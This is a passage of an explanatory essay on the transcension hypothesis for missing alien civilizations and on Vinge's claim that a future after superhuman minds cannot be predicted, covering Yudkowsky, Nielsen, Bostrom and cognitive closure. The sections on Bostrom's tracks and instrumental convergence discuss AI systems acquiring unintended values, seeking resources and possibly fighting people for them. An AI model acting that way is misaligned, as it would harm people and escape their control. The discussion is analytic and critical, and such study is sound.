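Planet surveys show a mismatch of roughly the kind Smart predicts. In 2012 Jason Wright and colleagues found, from stellar wobbles, that about 1.2 percent of nearby Sun-like stars have a "hot Jupiter", a giant planet in a very close orbit. Astronomers using the Kepler telescope, which detected transits, found them around only about 0.5 percent of its stars, even after allowing for tilted orbits. This is more likely to be because the two surveys chose different stars than because of transcension, since wobble surveys leave out close pairs of stars, around which such planets are rare. Hot Jupiters are also unlikely to have been home to civilizations.

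A photograph would be a much better test. In 2024 astronomers used Webb to image Epsilon Indi Ab, a cold giant planet of about six Jupiter masses first noticed through its star's motion. If a planet with a well-measured mass and orbit did not appear in a sufficiently deep image, its absence would be very hard to explain away. For Earth-sized planets this test is still decades away. Earth moves the Sun at only 9 centimetres a second, and the best spectrographs can't yet reliably measure a wobble that small.

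### Could a 2.8-metre black hole feed visibly?

Smart also proposes looking for X-ray binaries in which a planet-mass black hole feeds on a Sun-like star about 1,000 times its mass. A black hole with Jupiter's mass would fit this description, since the Sun is 1,047 times as massive as Jupiter.

A Jupiter-mass black hole could be detectable despite its small size. Light pushes outward on infalling gas, and above a brightness called the Eddington limit, it drives the gas away. The limit is proportional to mass, and for a black hole of this mass it is about 1.2 × 10²⁸ watts, some 30 times the Sun's output. X-ray telescopes could detect a source that bright across much of the galaxy.

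Getting enough gas into the black hole would be difficult. To shine at the limit with an efficiency of 10 percent, it would have to take in about 1.3 billion tonnes a second, roughly 1,000 times what the Sun loses in the solar wind. At Jupiter's distance it would catch only about a gram of that wind each second, producing at most 10¹³ watts, far less than the Sun's X-ray output.

The black hole could draw gas directly from the star's surface only if it orbited at about 1.3 times the star's radius, completing each orbit in four hours. But when gas moves from a heavier body to a much lighter one, the orbit shrinks, so the black hole would pull off more gas and soon spiral into the star. A civilization would therefore have to lift gas off the star and deliver it to the black hole. At the full rate, the black hole would consume the whole star in roughly 300 million years.

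Such a system would look quite unlike ordinary X-ray binaries. The star would move at about 370 metres a second as the black hole circled it, while stars in known black hole binaries often move at hundreds of kilometres a second. Gas on the last stable orbit would circle the black hole about 2.3 million times a second, compared with about 220 times for a black hole of ten solar masses. Astronomers have found nothing like this. *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature* (Vidal and Kadian, 2026) lists 19 feeding black holes, and even the lightest has more than 2,800 times Jupiter's mass.

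Microlensing could still reveal planet-mass black holes that aren't taking in matter. When a compact object passes in front of a distant star, its gravity makes the star look brighter, for about a day if the object has Jupiter's mass. The OGLE survey in Chile observed about 35 million stars in the Magellanic Clouds, two small neighbouring galaxies, at short intervals for some twenty months. From these observations, Przemek Mróz and colleagues concluded in 2024 that compact objects with masses from below the Moon's to about 13 times Jupiter's make up at most 1 percent of the dark matter around our galaxy.

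This is a strict limit for theories of dark matter but hardly affects Smart's hypothesis. One percent of the dark matter would be enough for about ten trillion Jupiter-mass black holes, 5,000 times his highest estimate of the number of civilizations. Microlensing also can't distinguish a black hole from a planet of the same mass, since both bend light in the same way.

### Looking for waste heat

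Loeb thinks waste is the one thing even the most advanced civilization cannot avoid, because thermodynamics requires it. Anything that computes at ordinary temperatures should glow in the infrared.

The largest searches have used WISE, an American infrared satellite launched in 2009. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues checked about 100,000 galaxies and found none that turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into heat. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues searched about five million stars in our galaxy for collectors that would block at least a tenth of a star's light. They found seven candidates, all small red stars. Radio observations soon found sources near three of them, probably distant dusty galaxies whose infrared light had mixed with the stars'.

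These results count against some versions of the expansion hypothesis, but they give transcension little support. A tenth of the Sun's output is about two trillion times what humanity uses, so a civilization could use far more energy than ours and still go undetected. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) describes how a civilization could also stay hidden by releasing its heat at temperatures too low for WISE to detect, or by getting rid of the energy as neutrinos.

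A civilization could also send its heat into a black hole, but a planet-mass black hole would absorb very little. The rate at which a black hole can absorb heat is proportional to the square of its mass, and a Jupiter-mass one could take in only about 310 kilowatts from machinery at room temperature, roughly the power of 150 electric kettles. If Smart's civilizations live around black holes that small, they need another way to hide their heat.

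### Vidal's star-eaters

Clément Vidal thinks that astronomers may have been observing advanced civilizations for decades without recognizing them. He proposes that in some binary stars, which he calls "stellivores", a white dwarf (the dense remnant of a star like the Sun), neutron star or black hole is a living thing that feeds on its companion star. Smart cites the idea as a way to test his own, but stellivores would be visible to astronomers as some of the brightest X-ray sources in the sky.

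Vidal and Kadian base their case partly on power density, which Chaisson calls energy rate density. They calculate it by multiplying the mass that falls onto each object per second by *c²* and an assumed efficiency, then dividing by the object's mass.

| System | Number measured | Average power density (watts per kilogram) |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1 | 0.0002 |
| White dwarfs, energy from infall only | 130 | 0.005 |
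| White dwarfs, energy from nuclear burning | 130 | 0.14 |
| Neutron stars | 30 | 0.32 |
| Black holes in binaries | 19 | 0.41 |
| Supermassive black holes (comparison group) | 16 | 0.48 |
| Human body | not given | 2 |
| Candle | not given | 100 |

The main problem is that the comparison group, supermassive black holes in the centres of galaxies, scores higher than the candidate stellivores, though its members aren't candidates themselves. Averages overstate how high the candidates typically score, because a few very bright sources dominate them. The median for the 19 black holes in binaries is only 0.022, compared with 0.14 for the supermassive black holes.

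The high values also have a simple physical explanation. The Eddington limit is proportional to mass, so every steadily feeding object, whatever its size, has the same maximum power density of about 6 watts per kilogram. Anything that feeds near its limit will have a high power density, whether or not it is alive. Vidal and Kadian themselves concede that high power density is necessary but not sufficient for life, and they give the candle as an example.

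They therefore look for signs of control. A stellivore should switch its feeding on and off, so they exclude binaries that feed continuously. That rule should remove at least three of their own 19 black holes, including Cygnus X-1. They note that some white dwarfs keep a nearly constant surface temperature while their brightness changes greatly. Many neutron stars burst less often when gas arrives faster, as if they were storing fuel. The neutron star SAX J1748.9–2021 showed no X-ray pulses in 1998, pulsed intermittently from 2001 and pulsed steadily in 2015, perhaps because its magnetic field had changed.

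Vidal and Kadian also consider the geyser Old Faithful, which erupts regularly because heat and pressure build up and then reset, without any living thing controlling it. They distinguish binaries from geysers by arguing that geysers don't transform energy and that binaries erupt less predictably. The first argument is doubtful because a geyser turns heat into motion. Irregular eruptions are also no better evidence of control than regular ones.

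Astronomers already explain the switching as a cycle like a geyser's. Gas collects in a disc around the compact object until it is hot enough for its hydrogen to ionize. The disc then becomes more viscous, drains inward and cools, and the cycle starts again. If gas arrives above a critical rate, the disc stays hot and keeps feeding the object. Vidal and Kadian take their data on white dwarfs and black holes from two studies that tested this model. In both studies, the model largely predicted which systems were continuous and which were intermittent.

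Vidal and Kadian reply in general terms that physics can describe anything, living or not. A physicist could correctly say that Einstein was 172 centimetres tall and miss most of what mattered about him. They want researchers to build biological models of binaries and test whether they predict more than physical models do. That is a fair standard, but the stellivore hypothesis has not met it so far.

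One prediction in Vidal's book, *The Beginning and the End* (2013), is a black hole below three solar masses, which he thought a collapsing star could not produce. But the maximum mass of a neutron star now looks closer to two solar masses than three, so stars might produce such black holes naturally. A black hole below one solar mass would be a better test. Vidal also predicts that feeding binaries should be rarer in distant galaxies, which we see as they were when young. X-ray observations suggest the opposite. In 2016 Bret Lehmer and colleagues used about 70 days of Chandra telescope observations to study galaxies at different distances, and found that binaries with low-mass companions gave off more X-rays per unit of stellar mass in the past. They measured the binaries' combined light, not their number, so the result doesn't quite refute him.

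*Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, which Vidal co-wrote, argues that stellivores could use more energy than any civilization living on starlight from the same region of space. It puts the average for feeding black holes at 2.2 × 10⁴¹ joules a year. The averages in Vidal and Kadian imply about a thousandth of that, and the figures for neutron stars and white dwarfs differ by the same factor, so someone probably confused grams with kilograms. With the smaller figures, a stellivore that stayed in place would still use more energy than the starlight in its small region could supply, but one that roamed a star cluster would not.

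### Results that would count against transcension

Centauri Dreams suggests that a civilization drawing energy from a spinning black hole might be indistinguishable from a catalogued X-ray binary. If so, no observation of such a binary could count for or against it. Some other findings would matter more:

| Finding | Bearing on Smart's hypothesis | Who else would expect it |
|---|---|---|
| No signals at all | almost none | anyone who thinks that life is rare or leakage faint |
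| Many signals, each lasting a century or two | some support | those who expect self-destruction or quieter technology |
| A planet of known mass that no image can show | strong support | perhaps theorists who think the Big Bang made small black holes |
| Life as common on old inner planets as elsewhere | against | anyone who thinks that civilizations are rare or stay on their planets |
| Many visible civilizations millions of years old | strongly against | supporters of the expansion hypothesis |

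Astronomers have so far detected no extraterrestrial civilizations, and several different explanations predict this result. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes "mundanity", in which the galaxy has a modest number of civilizations whose technology never gets far beyond ours, so they build nothing conspicuous. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* also predicts no detections, but it gives no timetable of signals that astronomers could use to distinguish its explanation from the others.

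Finding a single ancient civilization would count against Smart's hypothesis but not refute it, because he allows for rare exceptions. But these exceptions should be the easiest civilizations to find. If an ordinary civilization leaks signals for 200 years and an exception transmits equally strongly for a billion, then one exception in five million is enough to produce half of all the signals passing Earth. At the 0.1 percent failure rate that Smart's comparison with pregnancy suggests, signals from exceptions would outnumber those from young civilizations by about 5,000 to 1. Unless exceptions are far rarer than that, the first signal astronomers detect will probably come from a civilization that never turned inward.

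## Vinge's claim that the future after superhuman minds cannot be predicted

Smart's predictions about radio signals and missing planets assume that people can predict, at least roughly, what minds far more advanced than ours will do. Vernor Vinge claimed that people can't do this even for the first minds smarter than their own, which he expected within decades. He worded the claim in several ways over the years, and some versions are much easier to defend than others.

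### Ulam, Good and Vinge

It isn't certain that von Neumann used the word "singularity". Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, paraphrases their conversation, just after quoting von Neumann directly on his worry that people may lose their curiosity about science. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer about the first draft, Ulam (1957) said he had written it hastily to meet a deadline. The singularity remark is about technology and ways of life in general and doesn't mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann also went on making forecasts. Ulam recalls that most of his guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were amazingly correct, though he expected another calamity almost immediately after the war, and it never came.

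The idea of intelligent machines behind Vinge's claim came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He developed the paper from talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He didn't argue that the outcome would be unpredictable, and he hoped the machine might be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

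Vinge combined Ulam's idea of a break in history with Good's explanation of what would cause it. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge dates his first use of "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel. He had reasoned that once the creative drive no longer came from people, what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He published the idea in January 1983 in a short piece for *Omni* magazine, writing that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding".

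In *Omni*, Vinge drew his evidence from science fiction, his own field. He thought writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. In his view, anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* lists other ways around the problem. Some authors tell the story through animals or through people whom the change has left behind. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters are in suspended animation while the rest of humanity vanishes.

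The difficulty is real, but it is weak evidence that the future can't be forecast. A novelist has to invent particular people with motives that readers can follow, whereas a forecaster can be right about a civilization's energy use without knowing what its members talk about.

### The argument in steps

Vinge gave the full argument at a NASA symposium in March 1993, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the original version of his best-known essay. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

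1. People will soon be able to create minds smarter than their own, through AI, computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology.
2. Those minds will make progress much faster than people have, partly by creating minds that are smarter still.
3. People can't predict what minds far smarter than theirs will do.
4. Therefore people can't predict what the world will be like afterwards.

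Vinge's argument depends mostly on the premise that people can't predict smarter minds, which he supports largely by analogy. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that minds running such simulations much faster still would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals.

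Vinge thought people usually underestimate how different superhuman minds could be. He uses "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that only runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind, sped up to fit a thousand years of "doggy living" into a short time, would reach any human insight. He expects strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. This expectation supports his claim better than the analogy with animals does, because it gives a reason why prediction might fail. People predict each other partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and that is hard to do with a mind that has no fixed boundary.

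The premise about speed is open to doubt. In his 1998 symposium, Hanson pointed out that people tend to make the easiest improvements first. IQ scores had risen for most of a century without accelerating, and computers had made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems got harder at the same time. The philosopher Max More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", added that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, all of which take time.

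The conclusion also doesn't follow from the last premise. Someone who can't predict a mind's actions might still be able to predict where those actions lead, or what they can't achieve.

Vinge worded the claim more strongly at some times than at others. In 1995 he told *Wired* magazine that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", a statement recorded in a database of predictions at Elon University. In the discussion that followed the symposium, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, claimed only that superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) called what lies beyond "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". In a later talk, however, he again said that the other side is unknowable, as Brand reports in *Non-Singularity scenarios*.

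The mild version is easy to accept but claims rather little. Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean just "big changes will come when we get superhumans", which Hanson considered too vague to debate. Vinge replied in the symposium that his intuition still favoured the strong version, but that a more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

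### Yudkowsky's three schools

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later separated the strong version of Vinge's claim from the mild one. He divided writers on the singularity into three schools and identified a core claim and a strong claim for each (Yudkowsky, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
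| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from the past | To know what a smarter mind will do, you must be at least as smart, so the future is "absolutely unpredictable" | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter again | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, until superintelligence appears | I. J. Good and Yudkowsky himself |

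The core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that forecasts still work afterwards and that the new minds won't change the pace. Smart's estimate of 250 to 600 years is a forecast of this kind, so it fits Vinge's core claim but not his strong one.

### The window and the event horizon

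Vinge did make predictions about the approach to the singularity. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and at the end of 2026 the later limit is four years away. AI systems now outperform specialists at a growing range of intellectual work, but nobody has built a machine that far surpasses people at all of it, as Good's definition requires. Vinge's window may still turn out to be right, although Good's has already passed.

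In his 1998 replies, Vinge also suggested watching how programmers built the largest systems. If they kept using conventional software engineering, he wrote, progress would probably stall as the systems became too complicated to manage. If they began to use non-deterministic, biological methods, the singularity was likely on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off the present boom in AI. Developers train such networks on examples instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, which is close to what Vinge had in mind.

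He was less successful at predicting the pace. In 1998 he rated a "very hard takeoff" the most probable outcome. By 2005 he described a hard takeoff as a transition that might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. In a soft takeoff the transition takes years, and people may not agree on when it started or ended. Events so far look more like a soft takeoff.

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described something similar in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and added that things were so far much less weird than one might expect. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) takes Altman's event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. In *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, McKay stresses how little daily life had changed for most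 people.

Altman evidently meant a point of no return rather than a limit on prediction, because in the same essay he forecasts systems that produce novel insights in 2026. The metaphor suits that meaning quite well, since a traveller might not notice crossing a black hole's horizon but could never turn back. It may not apply to AI development, though, which companies and governments could in principle still halt. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 Altman said he had thought about "the next thing", meaning what comes after superintelligent AI, for the first time in more than a decade. If Vinge's strong claim were literally true, he could work out little about what comes next.

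### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play nearly that well, so they can't have known all its moves in advance.

This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't rule out guessing many of the moves. Even a beginner can often see that a player is about to recapture a piece. Suppose a weaker player can guess each of a stronger player's moves with 90 percent accuracy. The chance of guessing all 40 moves in a 40-move game is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent, and a single missed move can decide the game.

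The result is much easier to predict. Chess organizations rate players on the Elo scale, on which a player with an advantage of *D* points has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Under the formula, a player with a 200-point advantage has an expected score of 76 percent. This rises to 91 percent at 400 points and to 1/1.01, or about 99 percent, at 800 points. A club player rated 1,700 who plays a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2,500 should therefore expect to score about one point. Both players could predict this score before the first game, though the club player couldn't predict how any of the games would go.

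Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses its title to describe how people become less sure of a capable agent's exact actions and more sure of the final outcome. The article rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the point to programmers, who have to give up the ability to predict a chess program's exact moves without a computer's help if it is to play better than any human. In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a passenger whose friend is driving through an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but is confident that they will reach the airport.

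So the claim that you must be as smart as a mind to know what it will do holds for a chess player's individual moves but not for the result of the game. This refutes "absolutely unpredictable", but the 99 percent figure can't be carried over to superintelligence, because the chess forecast depends on knowing what the stronger player wants, what the rules allow and how large the difference in skill is.

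### When the goal is unknown

Suppose the club player thinks there is an even chance that the grandmaster has taken a bribe to lose. A grandmaster can lose to a club player almost at will, so the grandmaster's expected score drops from 99 percent to about 50 percent. A still stronger opponent would be no easier to predict, because extra skill makes opponents more likely to get the result they want, but the club player still doesn't know which result that is.

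This holds quite generally. If *g* stands for each goal that an agent might have, the probability of a result *R* is

P(R) = Σ P(g) × P(R | g)

For a very capable agent, the last factor is close to 1 when *R* is what the goal requires and close to 0 otherwise. The probability of each result is then roughly the probability that the agent wants it. Vingean uncertainty therefore replaces the question of what a smarter mind will do with the question of what it wants, which may or may not be easier to answer.

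Knowing the rules matters nearly as much. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) remarks that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock over the board. Someone who knows the rules can also tell when skill won't help. A perfect player can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and even a brilliant chess player can't win with only a king left. A superintelligence would act in the physical world, where people don't know all the rules and may not think of all the moves.

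The difference in skill is also harder to know than in chess, because Elo ratings summarize many past games and a mind that doesn't exist yet has no record. Even in chess, a single rating leaves out differences between particular skills. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes a story in which a character replaces the one big gap in rating with many small differences in skill, most but not all of which favor the same player. An AI might be far better than people at designing computer chips and only slightly better at guessing how a parliament will vote. A forecaster would have to identify which of these abilities the outcome depends on.

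### Limits that bind any mind

Some forecasts don't require any knowledge of goals. In the 1998 symposium, Michael Nielsen argued that Vinge's position depends on three hypotheses:

- **The dominant AI hypothesis**: within a few decades, AIs will dominate every area of life on Earth in which human superiority has mattered.
- **The incomprehensibility hypothesis**: once that happens, people will be unable to make predictions. Despite its name, this is a claim about predicting and not about understanding.
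- **The defeatist hypothesis**: new technology will make possible everything that physics allows, so there is no point in trying to predict.

Nielsen thought the dominant AI hypothesis highly questionable, because intelligence and dominance don't always go together. For example, the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and bacteria have done well in a world full of humans. Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria and added that people might mistake a superintelligence for a force of nature instead of recognizing it as a mind.

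Nielsen's objection to the other two begins with his definition of prediction, which is giving some futures a higher probability than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. One way to make such a prediction is to find out what no mind could achieve.

Nielsen's examples come from physics and computer science. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think nobody ever will. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, so even people with a complete theory of physics might keep discovering limits for a long time.

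His example from computing is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. A description of a few hundred bits can specify a circuit with 2⁴⁰⁰ gates. Working through it gate by gate would take about twice as many steps as the 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits that are the most that Krauss and Starkman calculate any civilization could process. Nielsen wrote that the problem provably has no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. At the time, computer scientists had proved this only for ordinary computers that don't use randomness. They had good reasons to believe it for quantum computers, but no proof.

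Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, any goal that humans could state and measure objectively would be attainable, but he conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable.

Later work on chaos adds more everyday limits on prediction. AI Impacts considers a pinball bouncing among round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. If someone knows the initial position to within the width of an atom, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is as large as the disks, because 5¹² is about 240 million. No amount of intelligence can remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the limited precision of the initial measurement.

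A superintelligence could get around some of these limits by correcting course, as a pinball player does with the flippers. But where it can neither foresee nor correct events, its skill no longer makes the outcome predictable, even to people who know exactly what it wants. Limits on a smarter mind can therefore make the future either harder or easier to predict.

Physical limits exclude some futures, such as a galactic empire whose capital communicates instantly with its colonies, but they don't favour one government or economy over another. Nielsen admitted that he wasn't sure anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve.

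### Bostrom's tracks

Nick Bostrom tried to fill that gap by starting from what superintelligences would want. In the symposium he objected that Vinge's claim, taken strictly, means that people can't know what the world will be like after the singularity, as well as that they don't know now. He thought people could know something about it, because they would create the first superintelligences and so could influence what those superintelligences value.

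Bostrom's "track hypothesis" begins with people creating a superintelligence and giving it their values, or becoming superintelligent themselves. The superintelligence has technology powerful enough to arrange the world to suit those values, and it has no reason to change the most basic ones. The future therefore settles into whichever state best satisfies those basic values. Each value that the creators might plausibly choose defines one such state, and Bostrom pictured the possible futures as a fairly small number of tracks. Once events were on a track, they would follow it to the end.

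This fits the formula for *P(R)*. If there are ten plausible sets of values, people can give each of ten futures a probability. Under the hypothesis, they can estimate those probabilities by studying the people who build AI instead of superhuman minds.

This works, however, only if one superintelligence, or a group with the same values, becomes dominant. If several compete, Bostrom thought economic reasoning might still predict parts of their behaviour, but the resulting world might not be what any of them wanted. It may also be hard to work out which outcome would best satisfy a given value. Bostrom asked, for example, what the universe would have to look like to contain as much pleasure as possible, and left the question open.

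The weakest step in the argument is the one from the creators' values to the machine's. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could end up with unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake. He later came to think such mistakes quite likely, and argued in a book reviewed by Goertzel (2015) that advanced AI could therefore threaten humanity's existence. Today's developers train a neural network until it behaves acceptably in tests, rather than writing values into it directly, and they can't be sure what it would do in situations the tests didn't cover. The future may still follow certain tracks, but people can't list them by asking AI companies what they want.

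Yudkowsky, then a teenager, took nearly the opposite view in the same symposium. He expected a superintelligence to work out for itself what was truly worth doing, and warned against giving it arbitrary goals. He later came to think instead that a mind's goals depend on how people build it.

### What almost any goal would require

We may be able to predict a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its goal. Computers, energy and money are useful for nearly everything, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips could both use more electricity. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it under the name "instrumental convergence". Bostrom's wave of colonization follows from the same reasoning, applied on a cosmic scale.

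A small model shows how the argument works. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a single final outcome, and the second leads to a choice among three others. If we pick the agent's goal by assigning a random value to each of the four outcomes, the best outcome is behind the second door three times out of four. For most goals, the better choice is therefore the one that keeps more options open. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems of this kind. Resources usually give an agent more options, so their work seems to support the idea that seeking resources is useful for most goals.

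But the model leaves out what it costs to get through the door. Suppose that the values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and that an agent that tries the second door fails with probability *q* and ends up with nothing. The share of goals that favour the second door is then

¾ × (1 − q)

If the chance of failure is one in two, trying is the better choice for only three in eight goals. Once the risk exceeds one in three, the door with a single outcome is better for most goals. An AI that would have to fight people or other AIs for resources might well decide not to.

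Philosophers have recently raised similar objections. In 2024 J. Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly selected desires. He found that such agents, if rational, lean somewhat toward leaving less to chance, keeping their present desires and having more choices later, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. In 2025 Christian Tarsney concluded that the argument contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because one cannot always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thought it more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. The model with the doors gives the same result, since *q* is small for such an agent.

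Another objection is that advanced minds may not have fixed goals. Goertzel compares Bostrom's view with that of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute, who treat intelligence as an open-ended process in which goals form and change. If they are right, the track hypothesis and the argument about resources are both much weaker. But a mind with changing goals would have an extra reason to collect resources, since it couldn't know what it would need later.

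We can therefore reasonably guess that a superintelligence facing little resistance would seek resources, but this is a poor guess about an AI only somewhat more capable than its rivals. Even when the guess is good, we can't infer from it whether the superintelligence would want distant stars or, as Smart supposes, the densest matter close to home.

### A fog instead of a wall

Hanson accepted that new kinds of minds would make the future harder to see, but he rejected Vinge's opaque wall. "I see no sharp horizon", he wrote, and he compared the future to a landscape that fades into a fog of possibilities. He noted that Vinge had used present-day ideas about minds to draw conclusions about strange future ones, which would hardly be possible if those ideas stopped working at the wall. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, preferred the term "concept horizon", because a horizon's position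 depends on the observer and changes as the observer moves.

If Hanson is right that the limit on prediction is a fog rather than a wall, forecasts get gradually worse the further ahead they reach, and broad ones stay useful longer than detailed ones. A wall would make all of them fail at the same date. The chess example and Nielsen's limits both support Hanson's view, since they show that some statements about smarter minds remain reliable when others do not.

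How far ahead forecasters can see depends on the pace of change. If they can see 20 years ahead at today's pace, they could see only two years ahead if change became ten times faster, and about a week ahead if it became a thousand times faster. In calendar time, a gradual loss of foresight that begins a week from now is much like an abrupt limit on prediction.

Hanson came to see timing as the central issue. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that it's hard to envision what our descendants might become in a billion years. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected superhuman AIs within a few decades and a transformation within a few years after that. In a soft takeoff, people could keep revising their forecasts as events unfolded, and the limit of what they could foresee would keep moving forward, much as it does now.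 In a hard takeoff of less than 100 hours, they would hardly have time to make a new forecast before it was out of date.

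## Whether some truths are closed to human minds

People might understand superhuman minds once they exist, even if nobody can predict what those minds will do. Vinge doubted that we could do either. He thought posthumans would be to us as we are to goldfish, which stay "permanently clueless" about the human world. A visitor from 1700 could not have predicted mobile phones but could learn how they work after a few years at school. Vinge's comparison holds only if studying posthumans would help us as little as school would help a goldfish.

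### Bats, long proofs and electrons

People who say "we could never understand it" may mean only that they can't imagine an experience. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made this limit famous in a 1974 essay about bats, which find insects by listening to the echoes of their own calls. Biologists can record the calls and trace the signals in a bat's brain, but they can't imagine what the hunt is like for the bat. Nagel used "what it is like" to mean "how it is for the subject himself", according to a footnote reproduced in Closer to Truth's *Nagel's Mind and Cosmos*. This inability has little to do with intelligence, since even a brilliant person who was born blind can't imagine seeing red.

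An explanation can also be too long. Suppose a proof has a trillion lines, each of which follows obviously from earlier ones. Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need about 32,000 years to finish. A million people could share the work and finish in under two weeks, but each would know only that their own million lines were correct.

A goldfish's inability to understand electrons is different. It can't form the concept of an electron, so more time would not help it.

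It can be hard to tell whether someone lacks time or a concept. In 1987 the logician George Boolos described a conclusion that follows from five short premises. Proving it in first-order logic, the standard kind, would take far more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the proof takes about a page in second-order logic, which also allows general statements about properties. A mind that knew only first-order logic would seem to need more time and paper, but it would actually need a new concept.

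Some barriers to knowledge would stop any mind. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) point out that no creature, however intelligent, could observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, and that even a perfect mind couldn't foresee a truly random event. They don't count these as limits of human understanding. A black hole's horizon is the same kind of barrier, so if Smart's civilizations are hidden behind one, that doesn't mean we couldn't understand them.

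### From rats and monkeys to us

Philosophers call the goldfish's condition cognitive closure, a term from Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He defines a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or understand that theory.

McGinn argues that minds, like bodies, are products of evolution and differ between species. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and we can grasp things that monkeys can't, so it would be surprising if we could grasp everything. He adds that a property is no less real because some mind can't conceive of it. Electrons existed long before anyone had the concept, and monkeys are made of them even though they can't conceive of them.

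The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, report that he regards the existence of such limits as a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology. He attributes science to a "science forming faculty" that makes some theories available to us and puts others out of reach. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that any finite mind has built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". If Fodor is right, a superintelligence would have mysteries of its own, which might include a few things that humans find easy.

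Nagel reached a similar conclusion in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. He imagined people whose minds never develop past the age of nine and who could not conceive of much that we know. He saw no reason why other beings could not be as far ahead of us as we are of those people. The philosopher T. R. Edward explains that anyone who thinks reality contains only what we could conceive must deny that such beings are possible.

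Another philosopher, Donald Davidson, had challenged this view in 1974 by arguing that we would have no grounds for calling something a language if we couldn't translate it into ours. If he was right, we could express any truth that another mind could state. But *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* replies that we can have the words for a truth without being able to conceive it. A child's language contains the words for many truths that the child can't yet conceive, and our language might contain the words for truths that no adult will ever be able to conceive.

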